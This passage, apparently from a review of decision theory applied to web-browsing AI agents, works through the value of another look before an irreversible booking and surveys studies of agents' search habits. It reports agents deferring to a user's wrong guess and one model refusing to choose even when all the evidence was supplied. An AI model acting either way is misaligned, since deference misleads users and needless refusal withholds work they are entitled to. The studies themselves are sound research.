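The review could not make the expected result worse in either column. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general: for an ideal decision-maker, the expected result of deciding after a free observation is never lower than that of deciding at once. It is higher if there is any chance that the observation will change the decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a few lines. Write *g*(*e*, *a*) for what act *a* contributes to the expected result when the finding is *e*, as in the cells above. Then

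Σ*e* max*a* *g*(*e*, *a*) ≥ max*a* Σ*e* *g*(*e*, *a*).

The right-hand side is the result of choosing one act whatever the finding. On the left, the decision-maker chooses the best act for each finding and is free to choose the same one every time, so the left-hand side cannot be lower.

Skyrms reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched an earlier version of Good's result in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The result also extends to evidence that only makes something more probable, such as a glimpse in poor light. The decision-maker needs to trust the coming change of mind, which means that, supposing they will end up 70% sure of something, they should now regard it as 70% likely.

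Skyrms lists several assumptions behind the proof, and a browsing agent can violate most of them. One is that looking doesn't change the situation. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. For an agent comparing hotels, the more common problem is that someone else books the last room while the agent is reading.

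The decision-maker must also expect to interpret the finding correctly and then choose the best act based on it. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has good reason to refuse free information, because they are about to receive a "mindworm" that will make them believe the opposite of whatever they observe. Language models are less impaired than this prisoner, but Xie and colleagues found that extra searching made models worse at declining questions that had no answer. Good's theorem applies only to a reader who draws the right conclusions, so a free look can still have negative value for an actual agent.

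A more philosophical exception arises in evidential decision theory, where an act counts as better if choosing it would be a sign of good things, even when it does not cause them. In the variant of Newcomb's problem that Skyrms uses, a subject can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 into the opaque box only if a fairly reliable test predicted that the subject would take it alone. The experimenter then offers a free peek into the opaque box. Whatever the subject sees, they will then want both boxes, and wanting both is a sign that the million is missing. A follower of evidential decision theory would therefore turn down the peek.

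### Waiting before an act that closes off learning

A mistake at the refundable rate costs only €5 because the user can still act on what they learn after booking. At the non-refundable rate, the same email arrives too late to be useful. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed this difference in 1974 for decisions about land. Learning how valuable a forest is helps only while it is still standing, because the owner can then still choose whether to cut it down. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to hold back from an irreversible act, which economists call the irreversibility effect.

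Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its expected value will take irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. The agent in Ghent makes a cruder substitution when it records an 80% chance of parking as "this hotel has parking". Once it treats parking as certain, the formula gives every further look a value of zero.

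Arrow and Fisher called the extra worth of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In the two-period model of Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, it is

quasi-option value = value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning.

To apply this to Ghent, suppose the details page is down, but the hotel will answer an email tomorrow for free, and the room will still be available then with probability *β*.

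| | Non-refundable rate | Refundable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Book today | 0 | 39 |
| Wait without learning anything, then decide | 0 | 39*β* |
| Wait for the answer, then decide | 40*β* | 40*β* |
| Quasi-option value | 40*β* | *β* |
| Waiting for the answer is better if | *β* is above 0 | *β* is above 0.975 |

The agent should wait at the non-refundable rate even if the room will probably be gone tomorrow, but at the refundable rate it should wait only if the room is almost certain to still be there.

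*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the whole decision. For the refundable rate with *β* = 0.9, the quasi-option value is 0.9, because an agent that waits does better with the answer than without it. But waiting is worth 36 and booking today is worth 39, so the agent should book, and the chance to learn adds nothing to what it gets. Under Traeger's decision rule, which accounts for this, an agent should act now only if the expected gain from acting, compared with never acting, exceeds the quasi-option value plus what waiting would be worth without any learning. Here, 39 exceeds 0.9 + 35.1 = 36.

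Arrow and Fisher's argument still allows some irreversible acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the quasi-option value as a correction for people who ignore the chance to learn. It works like a tax on the irreversible option, and some projects are still worth doing after the tax. A complete analysis, like the table above, already includes the chance to learn, so it needs no separate correction.

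### When the irreversibility effect fails

The argument for waiting assumes that the decision-maker can learn without acting. A. Myrick Freeman, and independently J. R. Miller and F. Lad, pointed out in 1984 that sometimes the only way to get the information is to act. Fisher and Hanemann agree and give the example of oil off the California coast, where nobody knows how much there is until someone drills. In such cases the wish to learn favours some development, although an exploratory well may be enough. They add that uncertainty about environmental damage usually calls for research, which does not require any development. An agent on a booking site can mostly learn without booking, since details pages, cancellation terms and total prices are normally visible before payment. If a site reveals something only to paying customers, a refundable booking for one night can serve the same purpose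 as the exploratory well.

The effect is also less certain when the question is how much to do rather than whether to act. Someone who expects to know more later can also expect to adjust later, which can be a reason for less caution now. In 1980, Larry Epstein derived conditions under which better information later leads to more caution now, and others under which it leads to less. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither set, so his conditions don't determine whether the prospect of learning favours deeper cuts in emissions. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose consumption may turn out to be harmful. In their model, the prospect of scientific progress leads people to cut back earlier only if their prudence (how strongly uncertainty makes them save for the future) is more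 than twice their aversion to risk.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that these results make the effect look more fragile than it is. They argue that two conditions the literature treated as necessary are only sufficient, so the effect can occur without them. In one published counterexample, a small change to the benefit function restored the effect even though the condition still failed. They regard the real exceptions as special cases that probably matter little in practice. They base that judgement on how plausible the functions look, not on data, and Fisher was defending a result of his own. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a more intuitive test: the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker keeps more options open.

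This dispute matters for climate policy, but much less for most browsing agents, because the original result covers all-or-nothing choices such as paying for a room. The dispute could matter for an agent that decides how many nights to book or how much stock to order.

### Opening options one at a time

The agent in Ghent began with a list of 42 hotels, so it also had to decide which to examine and when to settle for the best one so far. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves an idealised form of this problem. A searcher, Pandora, faces a set of closed boxes, each containing a reward. She doesn't know how large each reward is, but she knows the probabilities of the possible rewards in each box and the fee for opening it. She can open the boxes in any order, stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found.

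Each box has a reservation price *z*, which solves

*c* = E[max(*v* − *z*, 0)],

where *c* is the cost of opening the box, *v* the reward inside and E the expected value. In other words, *z* is the reward in hand at which the expected improvement from opening the box exactly equals the cost. If the box contains *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, the equation gives *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*. For a box that is equally likely to contain 100 or 0 and costs 10 to open, the reservation price is 100 − 10/0.5 = 80. Someone who already has 80 would have an even chance of gaining 20, which is worth 10, the same as the fee.

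Weitzman proved that Pandora should next open the box with the highest reservation price and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. If only boxes like the one just described remain, she stops once she has a reward worth 80. As in the marginal value theorem, she compares what she has with what she could get elsewhere, but only the final choice counts, not the rate of gain along the way.

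The best order for opening boxes can be surprising. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) simplifies an example of Weitzman's by leaving out interest. Box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal chance. Box B costs 20 and has a 20% chance of containing 240, otherwise nothing. A has the higher average reward, the lower cost and the better worst case. But its reservation price is 70 and B's is 140, so Pandora should open B first. Doing so is worth 78 on average, after costs, because she can skip A if she finds 240. Opening A first is worth only 75, because she will then want to open B whatever she finds.

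An agent that follows scent and opens the most promising-looking hotel first can therefore be searching in the wrong order. But a step budget can reverse the advice again. If Pandora may open only one box, A is worth 62.5 and B is worth 28. Weitzman warns that the rule no longer gives the best order when the number of boxes she can open is limited.

### Taking a box unopened

In Weitzman's version of Pandora's problem, the searcher must open a box before taking its reward. A browsing agent can skip that step, for example by paying for a hotel without reading its details page. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops Weitzman's requirement and gives each box a backup value in addition to its reservation price. The backup value is the fallback value at which taking the box unopened is as good as opening it first, after accounting for the time and effort of opening it. The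 searcher should take the box unopened if the fallback is worth less than the backup value, and open it if the fallback is worth between the backup value and the reservation price.

Both rates for the room in Ghent have a reservation price of 50 − 1/0.8 = 48.75. The reservation price does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are, because in Weitzman's problem Pandora can always leave a bad reward in its box. The backup value *x* does depend on them. Solving 1 = 0.2 × (*x* + 200) gives −195 for the non-refundable rate, and solving 1 = 0.2 × (*x* + 5) gives 0 for the refundable rate. The agent's fallback is not booking, which is worth 0. The agent should therefore look before paying the non-refundable rate and is indifferent about looking before paying the refundable rate, as in the first table. Paying the non-refundable rate without looking would make sense only if going without the room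 were at least as bad as losing €195.

The freedom to skip a look can also change the order of search. Doval describes a student with offers from two schools, A and B, who can visit either before accepting. A has the higher reservation price, so Weitzman's rule would have the student visit A first. But visiting B first is better, because if B turns out to be useless, the student can accept A without a visit. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, although efficient methods come close to the best result.

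Other variants are closer to web browsing. Shaposhnik (2025) analyses boxes that the searcher can open partly at a lower price, much as an agent can read a snippet before the page. In *Optimal Search with Costly Returns*, the searcher can either inspect an option first or choose it right away and pay if it backs out, as with a refundable rate. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) drops the assumption that the searcher knows the probabilities. An agent couldn't simply apply a formula from any of these variants to 42 hotels, but it can easily use Doval's comparison for a single box when it reaches the payment button.

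### Acquiring, transforming and probing

The value-of-information rule can rank only the looks available to an agent, and opening another page is just one kind. In 1994, David Kirsh and Paul Maglio distinguished pragmatic actions, which advance a task, from epistemic actions, which uncover information or make it easier to use. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) illustrates the difference with a Rubik's Cube. Turning one face changes the puzzle, while turning the whole cube only shows the player another side. The paper divides language model agents' epistemic actions into three modes, which might look like this in Ghent.

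| Mode | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Obtain evidence the agent does not have | Open the details page, or ask the user whether parking is essential |
| Transform | Put evidence it has into a more useful form | Set out the cancellation terms of three rates side by side |
| Probe | Produce evidence that does not yet exist | Change the dates in the booking form and see whether the parking option disappears |

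Liu and colleagues use Howard's formulation, in which the agent takes the action with the highest expected value for the later decision, minus the action's cost. They include "commit now" as an option with a cost of zero. An agent whose harness offers only search and page-opening cannot choose a probe, even if it estimates every value perfectly.

A real agent, unlike an ideal one, can benefit from transforming evidence it already has. Good's decision-maker draws every conclusion from the evidence at once, so putting known facts in a tidier table would be worth nothing to it. An agent that has the cancellation deadline somewhere in 50,000 tokens of notes may well decide better after copying the deadline next to the payment step. Liu and colleagues therefore define the value of evidence relative to the agent that uses it. They argue from examples and do not measure how much any of the three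 modes helps.

Probes need more care than the other two modes because they can change what they test, as with Costello's match. On a booking site, filling in the form to see the final price is harmless until the last click. An agent that expects one more confirmation page may treat that click as a probe when it actually submits the payment.

### Looking only one step ahead

To keep the computation manageable, Dong and colleagues have their agent value each question separately, as if it had to commit right after the answer. Weitzman's reservation price is also calculated as if the search would end after one more box. The shortcut is exact in his problem because the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. Facts about a single purchase often depend on each other, so the shortcut can give the wrong value.

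Suppose the user's van is either 1.8 or 2.0 metres high, and the hotel's garage has a height limit of either 1.9 or 2.1 metres. The agent considers all four combinations equally likely, and the van fits in three of them. Booking the room gains the user €50 if the van fits and loses €40 if it doesn't, so booking now is worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 40 = €27.50. Looking up only one of the two heights is worth nothing, because the agent would book whatever it found. Even if it learned that the limit was 1.9 metres, or that the van was 2.0 metres high, the van would still have an even chance of fitting and booking would be worth €5.

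Together, the two checks are worth €10 because they let the agent avoid the one bad combination. If each check costs €1, an agent that plans ahead will check the limit first, and check the van only if the limit is low. This costs €1.50 on average and raises the expected result to €36. An agent that looks only one step ahead sees a cost of €1 and no benefit, so it pays without checking.

If the probabilities are right, a one-step rule can make an agent commit too early but not search too long. When a single look is worthwhile, continuing is correct because the agent can stop afterwards. But several looks together can be worthwhile even when no single look is, and the rule misses these cases. Dong and colleagues use it for questions to a user, who can often settle a matter in one answer. It is riskier for purchases that depend on several conditions at once.

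### Whose probabilities?

All these calculations start from a probability, which for a browsing agent usually comes from the model itself. Dong and colleagues prompt the model to state how likely each possible user intention is, and again after each imagined answer. A model is well calibrated if events it rates 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. If it is badly calibrated, the formula starts from inaccurate probabilities, and its results can be precise but wrong.

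Before an irreversible step, overconfidence can cost an agent much more than underconfidence. Suppose the true chance of parking is 80% and the agent puts it at 99.6%. At the non-refundable rate, it values a decisive look at 0.004 × €200 = €0.80, which is less than the €1 cost of looking, so it pays without looking. This mistake costs €39 on average. Now suppose the true chance is 99.9% and the agent puts it at 80%. It spends €1 on a look worth €0.20, so the mistake costs €0.80. An agent that doubts its own calibration should therefore lean towards looking when a loss would be large and permanent.

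That advice can fail because an underconfident agent may not become more confident as it reads. If it still puts the chance of parking at 80% after every page, it will value each further look at €40 and never stop on its own. After fifty pages, it will have spent the €50 that a suitable room was worth.

The confidence levels that matter most here are also the hardest to check. At the non-refundable rate, an agent that is 99% sure should look again, while one that is 99.9% sure should pay. In a hundred similar bookings, the first would be wrong about once and the second most likely not at all, so it takes many hundreds of cases to tell them apart reliably.

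## Which results agents open and how the first one sways them

The earlier calculations of the value of another look assume that the agent looks when it is worthwhile and reads the result correctly. Logs and experiments show how closely real agents fit that description. The logs cover millions of searches but rarely record whether the agent was right about anything, while the experiments measure this only on small, artificial tasks.

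### What the logs show

DeepResearchGym is an open service that lets researchers' agents search fixed copies of the web. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests made to the service between June and December 2025. They grouped queries into one session if the queries came from the same internet address, continued the same subject and were no more than ten minutes apart, which gave 3.97 million sessions. Of these, 48% had only one query, and 90% of the rest had at most ten. In the older logs of human searches that they cite, 78% of sessions had one query, and the average was 1.7 queries per session.

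A language model then sorted about 339,000 pairs of consecutive queries by how the second differed from the first.

| Change of query | Share of pairs | Overlap between the two sets of results | New words that earlier results contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns to another side of the topic | 37% | 7% | 70% |
| Repeats the query almost unchanged | 32% | 78% | 21% |
| Narrows it | 22% | 23% | 78% |
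| Broadens it | 9% | 23% | 53% |

Almost a third of the follow-up queries were near-repeats, which mostly brought back documents the service had just returned. In fact-finding sessions, their share reached 43% by the ninth step. This looks like over-search, as when a forager stays in a patch it has already emptied. But the logs don't include outcomes, and some repeats may have been sensible checks. Others may have come from separate agents. The sessions came from only 558 internet addresses, about 7,000 each, so many probably belong to automated batches. If a researcher ran the same question several times in parallel, the grouping method could combine the runs, making them look like one agent repeating itself.

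The last column suggests that early results influence what an agent looks for next. Overall, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in documents that the service had already returned. This is weak evidence of influence, since documents on a topic naturally contain the words people use to search for it. By contrast, only 1.35% of sessions changed the number of results requested per query. Clients could request up to 100, but over 90% of sessions used 1, 5 or 10. The people who wrote the harness had probably fixed the number in advance.

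*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial systems instead. For the study, 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated their conversation histories, including the search traces. The averages below are for prompts that led to a search.

| Platform | Queries per prompt | Results per prompt | Share of results cited in the answer |
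|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43 | 13% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 17 | 20% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 41 | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14 | 34% |

The systems cited only a minority of the results they found, but citations don't show which pages they opened. Depending on the system and the setting, between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by results the answer did not cite. Amani and colleagues compared the claims with the full text of the pages, so they can't tell whether an agent had read the page, seen a snippet or remembered the fact from training. At least 15% of claims had no support in any result, and these were the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation right beside them.

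More searching did not reliably produce better answers. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. They then repeated those prompts with search switched off. GPT's factuality score fell from 3.50 to 2.81, so its few searches had been useful. Claude's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41, although its answers became less complete. Another model assigned these scores, and it came within one point of the human raters only 67% of the time, so a difference of 0.12 is small. Still, there is little sign that Claude's additional searches made its answers more accurate.

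### Opening a document or relying on its snippet

Neither study counts the pages that agents opened. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, could count them because they built the whole environment. They generated 1,000 fictional worlds, so the models could not answer from memory. Each world had a question, a known answer and between 19 and 29 short documents. An agent could search by keyword, which returned up to three titles with snippets, or open one document in full. Both actions counted towards a fixed budget.

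How often agents opened documents depended partly on how many calls they were allowed. In a test with eight calls, eight of the nine models with usable data opened a document supporting the correct answer at least 96% of the time when a search had turned one up. Opus 5 did so 99% of the time, and Qwen3-Next, the exception, 77%. In a different test with only three calls, Opus 5 opened the supporting document in 58 of 200 runs (29%), while the other models with reliable data did so in about 80% or more. Opus 5 therefore probably relied on snippets to save calls, rather than out of a fixed habit.

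Snippets in Xiao and Yu's worlds were unusually informative. They contained nine words of documents that were typically 17 or 18 words long, and often included the first name of the person in question. On the real web, a snippet is a much smaller part of the page and serves mainly as information scent. An agent that can rely on snippets alone in these worlds might do worse on a booking site.

### Swapping the first two results

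The three-call test varied the order of results. In one world, the agent was asked who had directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always contained the same three documents. One gave the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, another gave a wrong answer, Maren Morrow, and the third was irrelevant. Xiao and Yu ran each agent once with the Morrow document first and once with the Ashdown document first. The order effect is the difference in how often the agent gave the wrong name between the two orders.

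For comparison, each model also received the full text of all five documents about the director at once, with no need to search. The last two columns of the table cover only the runs in which the wrong document came first.

| Model | Order effect when searching (points) | Order effect with all evidence supplied (points) | Declined to choose when searching | Wrong after opening the correct document | Wrong without opening it |
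|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% | 66% of 181 | 100% of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% | 69% of 193 | 29% of 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% | 22% of 159 | 100% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% | 41% of 198 | 100% of 2 |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% | 0% of 58 | 43% of 142 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% | 12% of 175 | 100% of 24 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% | 16% of 190 | 100% of 10 |
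| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% | 34% of 165 | 51% of 35 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% | 4% of 192 | 100% of 8 |

Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. The tenth, Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its order effect is uncertain. When all the evidence was supplied, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

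The two conditions differ in the evidence the agent sees as well as in whether it searches, so the comparison does not show that searching itself makes agents gullible. Three of the five documents about the director name Ashdown and two name Morrow. A model that receives all five can count a majority, but an agent that searches once and opens both relevant documents has used its three calls and has one source for each name. Neither document is marked as more reliable, so the evidence is tied, which is likely to make any order effect larger. Xiao and Yu compare the two settings as wholes and do not attribute the difference to any single feature.

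Declining to choose is a reasonable answer to a tie, and several models mostly did so. Xiao and Yu count a refusal as not giving the wrong name, which is why GLM-5 has such a small order effect. It would have scored much worse in a test that rewarded only correct answers. But if two equally credible pages disagreed about parking at the hotel in Ghent, GLM-5's caution would be better than paying based on whichever page came first. That caution can also be excessive, since GLM-5 still declined to choose in about two-thirds of its runs when it had all five documents.

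Because of the tie, high error rates after opening the correct document do not necessarily mean that a model misread it, since a model that guessed at random would be wrong half the time. Random guesses would not depend on the order of the documents, though, whereas MiniMax's answers changed by 66 points when the order changed. MiniMax evidently treated the first document as the answer and gave the second less weight.

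Opus 5 shows the opposite pattern. It never gave the wrong name after opening the correct document, but it gave the wrong name in 43% of the runs in which it didn't open that document (37% after Xiao and Yu removed some misgraded answers). Making Opus 5 open the document might not eliminate these errors, because the agent chose when to open it and may have done so mainly when it already doubted the first result. The size of the order effect also depends on the interface. Earlier versions of the test had different rules for the budget and the results page, and Opus 5's order effect was 7 points in one and 36 in another.

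### Dead ends in the agent's history

An agent's own past searches can also influence where it looks. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that required a chain of four documents, such as which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. Before the agent began, they added to its context ten fabricated steps that followed the wrong chain, through the organising committee to an unrelated company. For comparison, they instead added ten steps of about the same length that went through irrelevant documents. The agent then had twelve calls of its own. They counted it as having changed course if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the correct chain.

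Qwen3-Next changed course in every run with no history, in 87% of runs with the irrelevant history and in only 23.5% with the dead end. Most of the drop therefore came from the history's content rather than its length. Of the other models, seven changed course 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant history, and MiniMax showed no difference. Fable 5 was not included because its safety filter rejects fabricated histories.

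Xiao and Yu call this a sunk-cost effect, but the agents may simply have continued the pattern of searches in their history. In research on people, the sunk-cost effect is linked to feeling responsible for a losing course of action, yet telling the agent that a previous assistant had done the work made no detectable difference. If the agents were just continuing a pattern, a harness that marks failed paths as failures, as SuperBrowser does with its list of dead ends, might help. The experiment doesn't test this, because the fabricated histories had no such labels.

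In a further, exploratory version with no fabricated history, the search tool steered the agent's first five searches towards the dead end and then worked normally. Opus 5 reached a sixth search in 99.5% of runs, but Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 21.5% and Qwen3-Next in 12.5%. Among the runs that reached a sixth search, every model except Haiku 4.5 changed course at least 77% of the time. For most models, stopping before the search improved was therefore a bigger problem than failing to change course afterwards, although some runs may have used up their twelve calls on opening documents.

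### When the user suggests a wrong answer

In the third test, the user added a wrong guess to the question, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane", and asked the agent to check it. This time the evidence favored the correct author, who was named in three first-hand records from the period, while three later records named the wrong one. The agent had eight calls, enough to find and read several documents on each side.

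Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy. Six other models lost accuracy, but at different stages of the search. Each cell in the last three columns gives the rate without a guess, then the rate with the wrong guess.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found evidence for the correct answer | Opened it once found | Gave the wrong name after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 99% → 100% | 19% → 12% |
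| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 100% → 96% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 77% → 39% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 99% → 90% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 100% → 98% | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 100% → 99% | 5% → 18% |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the evidence. The suggested name appeared in 79% of Luna's queries, up from 14% without a guess, and a keyword search for a name returns documents containing it. Xiao and Yu point out that this makes it impossible to tell a preference for confirming evidence from a habit of reusing the user's words. Qwen3-Next usually found the evidence but often did not open it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 nearly always opened it but still gave the wrong name much more often than they had without the guess.

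Correct guesses from the user raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so following a user's guess can be reasonable. The failures might also reflect deference to the user rather than a general tendency to confirm a hypothesis, since the models' own guesses had smaller and less consistent effects.

Xiao and Yu then told six of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next opened contrary evidence more often and became more accurate, with both rates rising by 22 to 40 points. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate while opening hardly any more evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened contrary evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Sonnet 4.6, which had not been misled, hardly changed.

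A second instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate, was less helpful. It barely changed Qwen3-Next's accuracy and lowered MiniMax's by 12.5 points. Xiao and Yu describe these trials as exploratory and used only one wording of each instruction. Still, the results show that the number of sources an agent opens is a poor measure of how well it checks.

### Taking the first offer

All of Xiao and Yu's runs ended in an answer, which a user can still question. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents spent money in a simulation. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid for one. The available actions did not include a refund. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

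Agents took the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and some never waited for a second one. Bansal and colleagues conclude that replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower rivals. Taking the first proposal would have harmed customers only if a later one was better. The three businesses were identical in a related test of listing order, but it is unclear from the account of the proposal test whether its offers were also identical.

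An agent that didn't know the offers were identical could still have committed prematurely, because that depends on what it could expect when it paid. Under Weitzman's rule, an agent should take the first offer if it is already good and the agent would lose a lot by waiting, but should wait if a better offer is likely to arrive and it would lose little by waiting. We can't tell these cases apart from how often agents take the first offer.

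Another experiment in the same marketplace gives better evidence of harm, because the businesses differed in their menus, prices and amenities. The customer's gain from a purchase was

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price and *V* the value of having the whole request met. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer who wanted parking and got a restaurant without it therefore lost the full price, much like the user in Ghent. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

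Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list, so it mostly did not widen their search. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business, but its customers were no better off. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists brought in more early proposals from unsuitable businesses, which the agents then accepted. If so, the preference for first offers left customers worse off, but the researchers did not test this explanation separately.

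### When everything is already on the page

Order could affect agents merely because they stop before reading the later options. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) ruled out one version of this explanation, that agents leave later pages unopened, by putting all the available information on one screen. Its mock shop, ACES, showed eight products in two rows of four. The study varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels across 500 random layouts for each of eight product categories.

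They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a product's appeal *U*, assuming that

probability of choosing product *j* = *e*^*U*(*j*) / Σ*k* *e*^*U*(*k*).

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to *U*, and price added −1.623 times its logarithm. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top would therefore offset a price increase by a factor of *e*^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1. The corresponding factor was about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 but only 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If all eight products were identical, by the same estimates Claude would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time.

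The models' preference for certain positions can cost buyers money, since it is strong enough to offset a doubling of the price. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4o chose a lower-rated product 71.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the better one. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data, so the bias did not come only from reading images.

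This appears to conflict with Xiao and Yu, who found almost no order effect when they supplied all the evidence. The difference in tasks could explain the conflict. A question about who directed a symposium has one correct answer, which most of the documents gave. Several decent products could satisfy a request for "a good stapler", so a slight preference for one position can decide which one the agent picks. Allouah and colleagues also tested older models, and position preferences can change with an update. Between the preview and the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the preferred row switched from the bottom to the top.

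*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) included newer models and used a task similar to the one in Ghent. It gave 28 models the same 3,600 choices between two or three New York hotel rooms, each in two different orders. Cards listed each room's price, location, rating, amenities and whether cancellation was free. Five models, all small open-weight ones such as Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, chose the first of two listed hotels 88% to 100% of the time, almost regardless of what the cards said. Four of them still did so at least 89% of the time when Kireyev made their answers more random.

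The other 23 responded to the hotels' features to varying degrees, although order still affected some of them. Mistral-Nemo 12B chose the earlier-listed hotel 81% of the time, while the Qwen3 models in this group leaned towards the later one. More capable models chose more consistently, but their choices differed from model to model. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393. This difference can reflect how a model weighs price against quality when the user has not stated a preference, so an expensive booking alone is not evidence of haste. Kireyev gave the models no tools and did not let them search, so the results concern how they compare options, not when they stop looking for them.

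### Errors that another look can correct

More searching can correct an error if the agent never saw the decisive evidence, but it can't be relied on if the agent read that evidence and still got the answer wrong. Luna and Sol, when misled by a user's guess, needed to find contrary documents, and Qwen3-Next needed to open those it had found. In ACES, the agents had nothing left to open. MiniMax usually had the right document open and still gave the wrong name 45% of the time.

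The difference changes what a look is worth. At the non-refundable rate in Ghent, booking at once is worth €0 on average, and opening the details page first is worth €39. That assumes the agent will not book if the page lists no parking. Suppose instead that it ignores such a page 45% of the time, a figure borrowed from MiniMax purely for illustration. Looking first is then worth

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 0.45 × 200 − 1 = €21.

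Opening the page is still clearly worthwhile, because even a careless agent sometimes heeds what it reads. But it gains only about half as much as a careful agent would, and opening a second page with the same facts would help only if the agent were likely to heed it after ignoring the first. The calculation also assumes that reading does no harm, which was not true of MiniMax when Xiao and Yu told it to look for contrary evidence.

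After a bad booking, the trajectory can help distinguish the two errors. If the agent paid without opening the details page, requiring it to open the page first might have prevented the mistake. That rule would not have helped if the agent had already opened the page and the page listed "no parking". The distinction is less clear when a snippet had already shown that there was no parking, because the agent may then have seen the decisive evidence without opening anything.

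## Judging whether the evidence is enough, and acting on that judgement

Before paying, an agent has to judge whether what it has read shows that the user's requirements are met, then act on that judgement by paying or continuing to look. The agent booking a room in Ghent misjudges its evidence if it takes "ideal for drivers" as proof of parking. If it instead writes "parking not confirmed" and pays anyway, it has judged the evidence correctly but failed to act on that judgement. The user may end up with the same room without parking in both cases, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which ability failed.

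### Grading the evidence behind an answer

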